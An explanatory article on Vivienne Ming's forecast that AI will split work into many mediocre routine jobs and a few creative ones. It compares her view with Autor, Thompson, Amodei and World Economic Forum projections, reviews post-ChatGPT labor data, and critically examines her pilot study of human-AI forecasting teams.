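# Vivienne Ming on AI, automation and the future of work

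## What does Vivienne Ming say AI will do to jobs?

Vivienne Ming, an American theoretical neuroscientist and entrepreneur, has argued since at least 2017 that AI will automate routine professional work as well as manual work. She expects jobs to split rather than run out, with many routine jobs that pay poorly and leave the worker little to decide, and a few well-paid ones for people who can work on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

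Ming studied cognitive science at the University of California San Diego and received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2006, with a thesis on how hearing encodes sound. She later became chief scientist at Gild, one of the first companies to use AI in hiring. Its software searched through 122 million people and gave recruiters a short list for each job. She co-founded Socos Labs, a think tank that consults on AI, neuroscience and education, and The Human Trust, a nonprofit that builds AI models for problems ranging from individual disability to economic inclusion. She makes her fullest argument about work in *Robot-Proof* (2026), a book that took her nearly ten years.

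### What counts as routine

Ming uses "routine work" to mean work made up of well-posed problems, which includes much higher-paid work than the term suggests. She explained to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s cyborg problem*, that people understand the question in a well-posed problem and know how to get the answer. A problem is ill-posed if the question or the way to an answer is still unclear.

Whether a problem is well-posed has little to do with how difficult it is. A radiologist who looks for a familiar kind of tumor on a scan needs years of training and may still get it wrong, but the problem is well-posed because the question never changes and there is a method for answering it. What to do about the tumor is often ill-posed. A young single patient and an older one with a big family can have the same disease but want different things from treatment, and no formula can determine which treatment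 is right. Ming used the example of these two patients in January 2017, when Dan Costa asked her about AI and jobs on PCMag's interview series *Fast Forward*. Nine years later, she gave Duncan (2026) a blunter test in *AI And The Future Of Work*, saying that if past data can define a job, an AI will eventually do it.

Augmentation, one of two ways AI can enter the doctor's office, means using it to make the doctor more capable. In the book excerpt *Becoming Robot-Proof*, Ming describes hospital staff who wanted 15,000 readings from a diabetic patient cut down to 15, because 15 numbers fitted their form and a person could take them in by eye. An augmented doctor would run diagnostic software on all 15,000, understand why it gave its answer, and spend the visit on what the answer means for the patient.

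Deprofessionalization means replacing a doctor, for example, with a cheaper, less skilled worker who operates an automated system. Ming called this "a dead-end race to the bottom" in a video reported in Tech Wire Asia's *Experts might have overestimated the influence of AI on jobs*. She usually calls it the Jiffy Lube economy, after the American chain of oil-change shops. She told Worth, in *Vivienne Ming Wants to Make You a Cyborg*, that mechanics did not disappear when oil changes became a standard procedure, but routine mechanical work stopped earning a premium. Mechanics who can reason about a fault they have never seen still charge well. High-school graduates who connect the car to a machine and follow its instructions do most of the other work.

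Others had described the same two futures. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind, 2018) describes one in which technology complements professionals, who work much as before but more efficiently, and another in which machines replace them, sometimes with operators quite unlike doctors or lawyers. Ming mostly adds a prediction about which will prevail in the market, and an explanation of why.

### The forecast, step by step

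Ming expects AI to take over well-posed work at every level of pay. In the 2017 interview she criticized the economist Jared Bernstein for assuming that automation happens only at the low end, and she listed farm workers, long-haul truckers, financial analysts and doctors among the people who would lose their jobs. She told Worth that much professional work consists of matching a new case to old ones, and that most of its economic value comes from the license or degree, which keeps competitors out. Once software matches cases as well as a radiologist does, the license is worth much less.

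AI may leave fewer tasks for people without reducing the number of jobs. Ming accepts the Jevons paradox, which Fortune (2026) traces to the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 Jevons observed that total coal consumption had risen even though better steam engines needed less coal for each task. Similarly, AI could raise the demand for workers even if each task needs less labor, but only if demand for the work grows enough. If AI halves the human hours in a diagnosis, total hours rise only if patients get more than twice as many diagnoses. That seems possible in medicine, where many people go without care, and less likely for a service that everyone who wants it already has.

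Ming says the new demand will come at both ends of the labor market. The notes to unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 672* (2026) summarize her view as a U-shaped demand for labor, with jobs eroding in the middle. In medicine, the top end is the doctor who takes the cases that software cannot settle, and the bottom end is the person who greets the patient, holds the scanner and starts the program. There are fewer jobs in between for professionals who made a good living from well-posed problems.

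If AI beats people at well-posed problems, it is unclear why employers would keep paying people for routine work. Ming said in 2017 that the remaining jobs would be sophisticated versions of service work, in which a person opens the door, runs the AI and sends the customer on. Employers would pay for physical work and personal contact, since the AI would supply the answers. But that holds only while robots stay clumsy or expensive, and in the same interview Ming described a friend's robot that moves through fields, tells crops from weeds and kills the weeds with millimeter precision. Jobs at the low-skill end of the U therefore look less secure than those at the high-skill end.

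Ming also thinks the supply of people who can do creative work hardly grows when employers offer more money, so their pay climbs while everyone else competes for the routine jobs. She told Lichtenberg that most future jobs "will be mediocre and have little autonomy." She pictured people in the middle going down a staircase. A travel agent loses her job to a website and finds another at 80% of the salary, and the next disruption takes her to 80% of that. Three such moves would leave her with about half her original salary.

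### The doctor and the operator

Ming's clearest argument for why the market would choose deprofessionalization is a simple calculation from the Costa interview. Friends of hers had a startup whose original product was an ultrasound wand with built-in neural networks that would diagnose patients as it passed over them. A family doctor who knew as much data science as biology might use the wand and work out a treatment plan with the patient. Or a "pair of legs" might carry the wand around while a computer printed the plan, and the visit would consist of nothing more.

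Ming guessed that the AI-assisted doctor would deliver 200% of the value of an ordinary visit at 120% of the cost, and the operator 80% of the value at 20% of the cost. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. She said that, given such a gap in labor costs, she found it hard to believe medicine would not shift toward using operators.

Whether it should drift that way depends on the measure. Per unit of cost, the operator gives 4 times the value of an ordinary visit (80/20), and the AI-assisted doctor gives 1.67 times (200/120). The order can flip if we subtract cost from value instead. As an example with invented prices, an ordinary visit might cost $100 and be worth $150 to the patient.

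| | Cost | Value | Value per dollar | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visit | $100 | $150 | 1.5 | $50 |
| AI-assisted doctor | $120 | $300 | 2.5 | $180 |
| Low-skilled operator | $20 | $120 | 6.0 | $100 |

Moving from the operator to the doctor with AI adds 100% of the original visit's cost (120 minus 20) and 120% of its value (200 minus 80). The doctor with AI therefore comes out ahead whenever the original visit was worth more than 100/120, or about 83%, of what it cost, which is true of nearly any visit worth making. If the visit was worth more than four times its cost, the operator is worse than even the ordinary doctor without AI, because the lost 20% of the value is more than the 80% saved on the cost.

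So on Ming's own numbers, a patient who paid the bill and could afford either would usually pick the doctor. For her fear to come true, there must be another reason to choose the operator, and there are two good candidates. One is a tight budget. A clinic with $12,000 and a long queue can buy 100 visits with the doctor, worth $30,000 in all, or 600 with the operator, worth $72,000. It would be perverse for the clinic to choose the doctor. Ming made a similar choice when she booked her travel on Hipmunk, a search site. She said that a travel agent, if she could have afforded one, would in some ways have served her better.

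The other candidate is a payer who bears the cost without receiving the value, as an insurer or an employer may. An insurer that gains nothing from a healthier patient compares only the costs, $120 against $20. At the prices in the table, the doctor is the better buy only if the payer captures more than about 56% of the value. This seems to be the usual situation in medicine, and it shifts the question from what AI can do to who pays for it.

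### Why more demand would not make more creative workers

The elasticity of labor supply is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%. Supply is inelastic when that percentage is small. Ming objects that the optimistic reading of Jevons ignores how supply responds to pay. "We're acting as though demand automatically produces supply," she told Lichtenberg.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the effect on pay and jobs depends on the supply elasticity. If demand for creative problem-solvers rises by 20%, and employers want 1% fewer of them for each 1% rise in pay (a demand elasticity of 1), pay rises by roughly 20% divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, pay rises by about 18% (20/1.1) and the number of jobs by only 2%. With a supply elasticity of 2, pay rises by about 7% and jobs by 13%.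 In the first case, nearly all the extra demand ends up as higher pay for people who were already at the top.

Ming expects demand for routine work to grow too, which would normally raise pay. But professionals displaced from the middle of the job market could hold pay down by competing for this work. Suppose demand for routine workers also rises by 20%, but displaced professionals increase the number of people willing to do the work at any given wage by 30%. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, pay falls by about 3% while jobs grow by 23%. Jobs can therefore grow while pay falls, but only if the supply of workers increases more than demand for them.

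Scarcity also affects the medical example. The doctor who costs 120% of an ordinary visit has two rare kinds of training. If competition for such people drives the cost to 180%, the visit must be worth more than 133% of its old cost, instead of 83%, for the doctor to be a better choice than the operator. At 220%, the $150 visit in the table goes to the operator. Inelastic supply is therefore another reason for the drift that Ming fears, even where budgets are adequate and patients pay for themselves.

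Ming's evidence that the supply of creative workers is inelastic is mostly about how long it takes to develop them. No six-week course turns a routine worker into a creative one, and in 2017 she said it takes 20 years to "build a person". That makes a low elasticity believable over five years but much less certain over 20. Ming herself says people can develop the necessary qualities, which is why so much of her work concerns schools and employers. AI might also increase the supply directly, by letting a nurse take on problems that used to need a specialist. Ming doubts that this happens by itself, mainly because few students in one experiment used AI well.

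### The Industrial Revolution and the end of drudgery

By 2017, Ming was already tired of the standard reply to forecasts like this one. People say they have heard such forecasts before, and that more jobs followed when machines displaced farm workers and weavers. She complained that year that the White House, Accenture and McKinsey had all acknowledged the problem in reports and then fallen back on the Industrial Revolution, a single story from 200 years ago.

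Part of her objection is to the speed of change. She told Costa that workers in the Industrial Revolution had a generation to recover and retrain, whereas a worker who retrains for six weeks today may find the new job gone as well. People like her, she said, were producing conceptually new AI systems about every two years. That interval isn't comparable to the 20 years of a generation, because it measures how often systems are invented. A radiologist is displaced when hospitals adopt a system, which can take them a long time.

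Her other objection is that current AI agents can do the whole process, including the thinking, which Ming regards as historically new. A calculator took over the low-level arithmetic and left its user to think about what to do with the result, she argued in UC San Diego's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof*. Displaced farm hands could move into factories and later into offices because machines were poor at mental work. If Ming is right, it is harder to say what work displaced office workers could move into.

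The textile industry, which Ming brings up as her opponents' favorite example, fits her forecast rather well. Automation turned a small, highly skilled craft into an enormous industry. Employment grew but the craft lost its standing, which is essentially deprofessionalization. The example is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment, but it offers no reassurance to skilled workers such as weavers or doctors.

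Ming is equally critical of the promise that AI will take over dull tasks and free people for interesting ones. For most of the workforce, she writes in the book, automating routine work "simply creates more routine". Her reasons are partly economic, since a former travel agent may love the idea of creative work but needs it to cover the rent. She also argues that people often learn how a problem behaves by doing the dull parts, so a doctor who never looks at the raw readings will be worse at judging unusual cases. Ming told UC San Diego that the people who worked best with AI stayed involved in the tedious parts.

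One of her arguments on this point is weaker. In 2017 she said that if people were only waiting to be freed from work to become scientists and artists, they would be doing it already, since neither pays much. But low pay stops people who have rent to cover, and Ming said in the same interview that nobody should miss out on becoming a doctor because they lack money. Her better argument is that people rarely make a long effort unless they expect it to be worthwhile, and that AI does not create that expectation by itself.

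### From 2017 to 2026

Most of this has changed little since 2017. One of the books Ming announced that year was *How to Robot-Proof Your Kids*, which is now the title of a chapter in her 2026 book, *Robot-Proof*. Other chapters are named "This Is Not the Industrial Revolution" and "Deprofessionalization". Socos Labs' *"The professional class is about to be blindsided by AI"* took its title from a 2018 interview in the Financial Times. In *In Conversation with Vivienne Ming* (2024), a podcast from the law firm Lewis Silkin, she discussed job disaggregation, the breaking up of jobs into separate tasks. Ming described the worker who stays in demand as an adaptive, creative problem-solver in 2017 and as a "creative, adaptive problem explorer" in the 2026 book, a small change that puts more weight on finding the question.

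Ming's view of unemployment has shifted. In 2017 she said that people would have jobs, though not ones they wanted, but also that displacement could leave huge numbers of people in Africa and Asia with nothing but time on their hands. Those two forecasts are hard to reconcile. By May 2026 she was saying plainly that AI would create more jobs and that the problem was who could fill them, although she still talks about how destabilizing mass unemployment would be. She also now worries that people who rely on AI passively will get worse at thinking, a concern she didn't raise in the 2017 interview.

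The biggest change in Ming's view is where she draws the line between machine and human work. In 2017 she borrowed a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, that AI could do whatever a person can do in one to five seconds of thought. By that rule, AI could make a diagnosis, but a doctor still had to choose the treatment because that takes longer. AI agents that work through a whole task have made the rule useless, and in 2026 she draws the line between well-posed and ill-posed problems.

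The new line is harder to test than a five-second limit, which anyone can time. Any task that AI has mastered can be called well-posed afterwards, so no result could ever count against the forecast. Ming's definition also treats a problem as ill-posed if it has an exact statement but no known method, such as an unproved conjecture in mathematics. A machine can search for the missing method as long as it can check its answers, so these are the ill-posed problems where a human advantage is least safe to assume. Ming's case is stronger for a doctor deciding what a particular patient would want from treatment, because there is no such check on the answer.

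## How does this forecast compare with others, and with the labor market so far?

David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Ming that work will not run out, but he is more hopeful about who could do the good jobs. In an essay in the magazine Noema, Autor (2024) argued that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting more workers do expert tasks. For example, a nurse practitioner might take on some of a doctor's work. Autor told Thoman, in *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*, that much medical care takes skill but is not at the frontier of medicine, and that people with solid basic training could do more of it with better tools.

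Autor shares much of Ming's diagnosis. He told Thoman that automation has mostly pushed office and factory workers down into food service, cleaning and security, and that people who worry about the number of jobs should worry about the value of expertise instead. But where Ming pictures the person holding an ultrasound wand as a "pair of legs" who needs to know nothing, Autor pictures a nurse who makes decisions with the software's help. Both could be right, because Autor is describing what AI could do, while Ming is predicting what the market will choose. Autor partly concedes this in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, where he says that market incentives steer AI much more than any notion of the public interest does.

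They also disagree about new kinds of work. Autor and his colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Ming writes in her book that AI will disrupt new jobs almost as soon as they exist. She claims that the pace has changed, so the historical figure can't disprove her prediction.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and his MIT colleague Neil Thompson also have a theory about which workers lose when machines take over part of a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two occupations that seemed equally threatened in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Computers could do much of both jobs, but the effects on the two occupations were opposite. Pay figures here are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

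| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned 9% more than accounting clerks in 1980. By 2018 they earned about a third less.

Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automation's effect on pay depended on which tasks were left. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with complex reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. In the stockroom, scanners and software took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part. Almost any adult can quickly learn the counting and stocking that remained, so more people entered the occupation and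 pay fell.

The theory assumes that each worker has to do all the tasks in a job that machines don't do, so an employer can't easily split off the simple ones. It also assumes that more expert workers can do less expert workers' tasks, but not the other way round. Automation therefore changes both the supply of qualified workers and the demand for them, so pay and employment can move in opposite directions.

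To test this beyond the clerks, Autor and Thompson compared government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and worked out which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost or gained. They scored a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%, and employment tended to fall. This is a correlation, though a broad one, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment could also have fallen because software made each accounting clerk so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

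Ming's two futures match the clerks' history quite well. Inventory clerks were deprofessionalized, and what happened to accounting clerks resembles augmentation. Autor and Thompson add a rule for predicting the outcome, which depends on whether the machine takes over the hard part of the job or the easy part. They apply it to medicine and reach a result close to Ming's clinic, in which AI diagnosis lowers doctors' pay. But they also count the gains to nurse practitioners who move up into the work, if licensing rules let them, and to rural patients who can't get a specialist now. Ming says much less about these two groups.

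### Does automating routine work create more of it?

Ming's claim that automating routine work "simply creates more routine" fits the same data poorly if it refers to the tasks within jobs. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reports Autor's finding that 64.5% of the tasks that disappeared were routine, while 75.6% of the tasks that occupations added were abstract, meaning they called for analysis or judgment. If Ming were right about tasks, most of the new ones should have been routine.

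Ming's forecast holds up better if we count workers rather than job descriptions, because a description counts once whether a thousand people hold the job or a million. Between 1980 and 2018, the United States gained about 940,000 inventory clerks and lost about 510,000 accounting clerks. Two occupations can't represent the whole economy, but Autor's remark about people moving down into cleaning and security also supports her forecast.

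Part of the trouble is that economists use "routine" for work that follows explicit rules, while Ming seems to mean work that leaves the worker little to decide. Cleaning a hotel room isn't routine in the economists' sense, because nobody has managed to write the rules down for a machine. Ming's claim would be easier to defend if it said that automating the expert part of a job leaves more people doing the simple part. An undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse described the result well in 2013: "we are machines, we are robots." But that result may not last. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon now plans to replace over half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the jobs that survive may be more technical and better paid.

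### Warnings of sudden job loss

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster change than Ming does. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest.

Amodei has reworded the forecast several times. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of those jobs, though a disrupted job may still exist. By May, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he was arguing that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. In June he again said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

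Ming's objection applies to the May version in particular. She would ask whether the person who used to do the 90% can do the other 10%, and Autor and Thompson would ask whether that 10% is the hard part.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave an even shorter timeline. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that AI would fully automate most tasks done at a computer, including those in accounting and law, within 12 to 18 months. Four months later, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* that Suleyman said AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. The two statements are compatible only if automating most of the tasks does not eliminate the jobs, which would contradict Amodei's original warning.

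Anthropic has also published scenarios that depend on how capable AI becomes. Jassem (2026), in *What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?*, reported a possible loss of one in five white-collar jobs in four years. Such a scenario is only as likely as its assumptions. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, say forecasts vary widely because of unknowns such as how fast AI will progress, how quickly businesses will adopt it and how well workers will adapt. Amodei's forecast depends mostly on speed, and Ming's on whether workers can adapt.

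### What employers expect

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* drew on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, who together employ over 14 million people. From their answers, the Forum projected that 170 million jobs would be created worldwide by 2030 and 92 million lost, a net gain of 78 million. Most of this change has little to do with AI, because the totals also include the effects of other trends, such as aging populations and the move to clean energy. The Forum projected that AI and information processing alone would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million.

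The list of growing jobs looks a bit like Ming's U. Farmworkers and delivery drivers gain the most jobs, data and AI specialists grow fastest in percentage terms, and clerical jobs decline. But job counts don't measure pay or how much freedom workers have, and employers may be poor judges of what AI will do by 2030.

| | Number of jobs | Quality | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming | More | Mostly mediocre, a few excellent | People who can work on ill-posed problems |
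| Autor | Enough | Could improve with the right tools | Trained workers below the top of a profession |
| Autor and Thompson | Up in some occupations, down in others | Pay tends to fall where expertise requirements fall | Experts who lose only easy tasks; newcomers where hard tasks go |
| Amodei, at his gloomiest | Far fewer entry-level office jobs | Very low pay for many | More skilled workers, for a while |
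| World Economic Forum | 78 million more by 2030 | Not measured by job counts | Farm and delivery workers, technical specialists |

### Jobs and hiring since ChatGPT

American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. It would have to more than double to reach the bottom of Amodei's range.

Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, compared unemployment in jobs where people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate many of the tasks with unemployment in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg reports that the exposed workers had not fared worse, and that McCrory expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI over the following year. This is decent evidence against mass replacement, but it could miss people looking for their first job, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last one. A graduate who can't find a first job in accounting, for example, isn't counted as an unemployed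 accountant. McCrory does say that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs has softened.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, measured how far the mix of occupations across the labor market shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and compared this with earlier periods of technological change. The mix had shifted only about one percentage point more than it had over a similar period in the early years of the internet, and part of the shift began before ChatGPT's release. A general upheaval would have shown up in these figures, but trouble confined to a small group of workers might not.

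Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found this kind of trouble in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay barely changed, and the job losses were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

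These results are more compatible than they might seem. If young people in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% drop in their employment would affect about a quarter of 1% of all workers. That would barely change the unemployment rate or the national mix of occupations.

It is harder to say whether AI caused the drop. Comparing workers within the same firm rules out some rival explanations, such as high interest rates that made technology companies cut back everywhere, but not a cause that hit junior staff in these occupations specifically, such as a correction after overhiring in 2021. The payroll records also don't show which firms had adopted AI. Autor told Issues in Science and Technology that employment growth among young people was down in every sector, and that the decline in software developers began after a peak in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.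 He said "we really don't know" how many jobs AI has taken.

The pattern also fits poorly with Autor and Thompson's prediction that AI would take over the expert tasks of junior programmers, which should lower entry-level pay and might bring more people into the field. So far the payroll data show fewer young people and steady pay. Perhaps AI has raised the level of expertise the whole occupation requires, as software did for accounting clerks, and shut beginners out. That would reconcile the data with their theory, but it also shows how hard it is to say in advance which tasks count as expert.

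Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone can't show whether chatbots or something else, such as weaker demand, caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. That resembles a step down Ming's staircase, but it doesn't show whether a second step follows.

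Radiology, one of Ming's own examples, is so far a counterexample to the idea that a profession loses its value once software can match cases. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years nobody would need radiologists. Autor told Thoman that they are now busier than ever, because reading scans is only part of a job that also includes consulting with other doctors and caring for patients. He doesn't rule out AI replacing them later.

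### Two predictions from 2017

In January 2017 Ming told Costa that children who learned to program in high school would not find a $120,000-a-year programming job ten years later. She didn't think such jobs would exist "for anybody", because AI that could write apps from scratch would be mature by then.

The forecast's ten years end in January 2027, and the part about pay looks wrong. American software developers had a median pay of $133,080 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Ming's $120,000 is about $155,000 in 2024 dollars, which is more than the median, but the best-paid tenth of developers earned over $211,000. The number of developers also grew, from about 1.26 million in 2016 to 1.69 million in 2024, although the Bureau changed its job categories in between. These figures predate the latest coding agents, so they would not show a more recent fall in pay.

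The children Ming had in mind are now in their mid-twenties, and developers of that age have fared less well. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. The Bureau's separate category of computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, shrank from about 295,000 in 2016 to 121,000 in 2024. Changes in the categories may explain some of that decline, but it fits the split Ming would expect between workers who carry out instructions and those who work out what to build.

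Her other prediction was about engineers. She described one who uses AI to debug a program and who, "three years from now", no longer writes programs but directs "a bunch of AIs" that do. If the three years ran from the interview, she was wrong, since nobody worked like that in early 2020. She may have meant it as an illustration of how fast a job can change rather than a forecast with a deadline.

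Ming's forecast describes programming in 2026 remarkably well. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, while about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Ming predicted how the work would change much more accurately than when it would change or how pay would be affected. A teenager who avoided programming because of her forecast might have missed several well-paid years, though she said that learning to solve problems "in programmatic ways" would remain useful.

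### The parts with no date or size

Most of the larger forecast can't be scored in this way. Ming says that most future jobs will be mediocre, but she doesn't say by what year or how large the majority will be. She predicts U-shaped demand for labor without estimating how much of the middle will disappear. In 2017 she put the creative class at 1% of people and said that she was making the number up. In her 2026 book she writes that workers will arrive in the morning and have a different job by the end of the day, but she gives no date for this either.

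The forecast implies that pay for creative work should rise quickly while the number of people doing it hardly grows, and that low-autonomy jobs should multiply with little increase in pay. Autor and Thompson's results suggest a different pattern at the top, where jobs that become more expert pay more but employ fewer people. To tell the two patterns apart, a researcher would have to sort occupations into well-posed and ill-posed work before looking at the pay and employment data, then follow them for perhaps ten years.

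## Do curious and adaptive people get more out of AI at work?

One part of Ming's forecast can be tested without waiting ten years. People who can do the well-paid work will stay scarce only if AI helps some people much more than others, and if whatever sets those people apart is slow to learn. If AI mostly helped beginners, or if anyone could learn to use it well in an afternoon, employers would soon find plenty of candidates for the good jobs. People must also still add something to what AI can do on ill-posed problems, or there would be no well-paid jobs at the top.

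Ming thinks the people who gain most from AI are curious, ready to accept that they may be wrong, and good at seeing other points of view. The main evidence for this comes from a pilot study in Berkeley, California, which she published in July 2026 as *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*.

### The forecasting experiment

Ming recruited 78 adults by flyer, 42 of them students at UC Berkeley, and put them in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI. The other 14, which she calls hybrid teams, each had one of four language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

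Each team got 10 questions, drawn at random from 30 on Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events. The questions were about economics, business and international relations, and the answers became known between November 2025 and January 2026. Teammates worked together, but each person entered a separate forecast. The four models also forecast all 30 questions on their own. Forecasting suits this test because forecasts are scored against what happened, so fluent AI prose can't mislead a grader, and a model can't have memorized answers that weren't yet known.

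Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Ming averaged these scores and multiplied them by 100, so 0.04 becomes 4 and 0.64 becomes 64. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 25.

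Ming then sorted the 42 people in hybrid teams by how they had used the AI. Automators took the model's answer with little reasoning of their own, Validators used it to check a guess they had already made, and Cyborgs reasoned back and forth with it. The analysis covers 77 people, because she excluded one from the group without AI.

| | People | Average error (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
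| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four AI models alone | | 4.6 to 7.1 |
| Polymarket's own prices | | 3.5 |

The Validators did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, so some of them must have been confident and wrong. The average error across all 42 people was 13.6 with AI, barely lower than the 14.7 without it. Ming argues that this average hides three very different results. It also hides how poorly most people used the tool, since the Automators and Validators would on average have done much better by submitting a model's own forecast unchanged.

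### What set the Cyborgs apart

Participants also took reasoning tests and filled in personality questionnaires. Among people with AI, those who scored higher on perspective-taking made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). Curiosity (−0.26) and intellectual humility (−0.25) were also correlated with smaller errors, but these results could be due to chance. General intelligence (−0.10) and fluid reasoning (−0.08), the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were barely correlated with error size. Among people without AI, every trait was correlated with smaller errors, with humility at −0.66 and the others all near −0.45.

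A sample of 42 people is too small to support Ming's conclusion that AI makes raw ability matter less and the traits of a good collaborator matter more. The 95% confidence interval around the −0.10 for general intelligence runs from about −0.39 to 0.21, which includes the −0.32 for perspective-taking.

The Cyborgs stood out much more sharply. They scored 6.5 on intellectual humility against 4.4 for the other hybrid forecasters, a gap of 4.1 standard deviations. The gaps were 4.0 for curiosity and 3.2 for perspective-taking. For comparison, the height gap between men and women is a bit under two standard deviations. Gaps of four are almost unheard of in personality research, which is a reason to wait for a second study before relying on these results. The Cyborgs also scored 1.7 standard deviations higher on general intelligence, so it's hard to say how much of their success came from curiosity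 rather than intelligence.

### Problems with the pilot

Ming labeled people as Cyborgs after watching how they worked, but she doesn't say whether the labelers knew the scores. If they did, they might have been more likely to decide that someone who did well with AI had reasoned with it. Even if they didn't, the pilot can't show that working like a Cyborg would make an Automator more accurate, because Ming didn't assign people to a style.

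The nine Cyborgs may also provide fewer than nine independent results. Teammates discussed the same ten questions, so if one found a good argument, all three probably used it. The nine could have come from as few as three teams, but Ming's statistical tests treat their results as independent.

The scores are also strangely close together, given that different teams had different questions. The confidence interval for people without AI implies a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points, but on a ten-question test, putting 70% on the wrong outcome instead of the right one for a single question changes a person's average by 4 points. Ming acknowledges the low variation and warns that it inflates some of the effect sizes, but she doesn't explain it. The one person she excluded had a score of −0.005, which is impossible for an average of squares, so at least one score was recorded or calculated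 incorrectly.

Parts of the paper's summary go further than its results. The Cyborgs' average error of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5, though the summary describes them as matching or even beating the market. Individual Cyborgs may have beaten it. According to the summary, people who deferred to the model also matched its performance, but the Automators' error of 10.4 was almost twice the models' average of 5.5 and well above even the weakest model's 7.1. Perhaps the Automators asked vaguer questions than Ming did when she tested the models alone, or changed the answers more than their label suggests.

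The title has a similar problem. To show that model benchmarks don't predict how well people do with AI, Ming would have to compare people who had Gemini with people who had Llama, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. Instead, Ming likens intelligence to a person's benchmark score and points out that intelligence didn't predict accuracy with AI.

Another possible explanation for the Cyborgs' success is that they copied the Polymarket price. Anyone who did so would have scored about 3.5, and Ming doesn't say whether she prevented it. The market is very hard to match by other means. Dominus (2026) analyzed 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a public test that gives forecasters the market price along with the question. None reliably beat that price, and 442 did worse. It would be surprising if Berkeley volunteers with older AI models got so close to the market price without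 seeing it.

Ming calls the results preliminary and says the groups are small and the comparisons between styles are descriptive. In the replication she is preparing, she plans to define the styles and the trait measure in advance and to assign people to styles where she can. She also plans to set a fixed time for forecasts relative to the market price, which matters because a later forecast can draw on newer information.

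### The Socratic model and the brain recordings

Another 30 people, in ten teams, used a small open model that Ming had retuned to ask questions and never give an answer. Nine of them (30%) became Cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main hybrid group. At the main group's rate, six or seven would have become Cyborgs, so the improvement is only two or three people.

The model also had drawbacks. People who would otherwise have been Automators had nothing to copy, and their error rose to 14.9, about the same as with no AI. Users rated their satisfaction at 1 to 2 out of 10. The Cyborgs in this group still had an average error of 4.2, even though the model gave them no forecasts to improve on, which makes it more important to know what other information they could look up.

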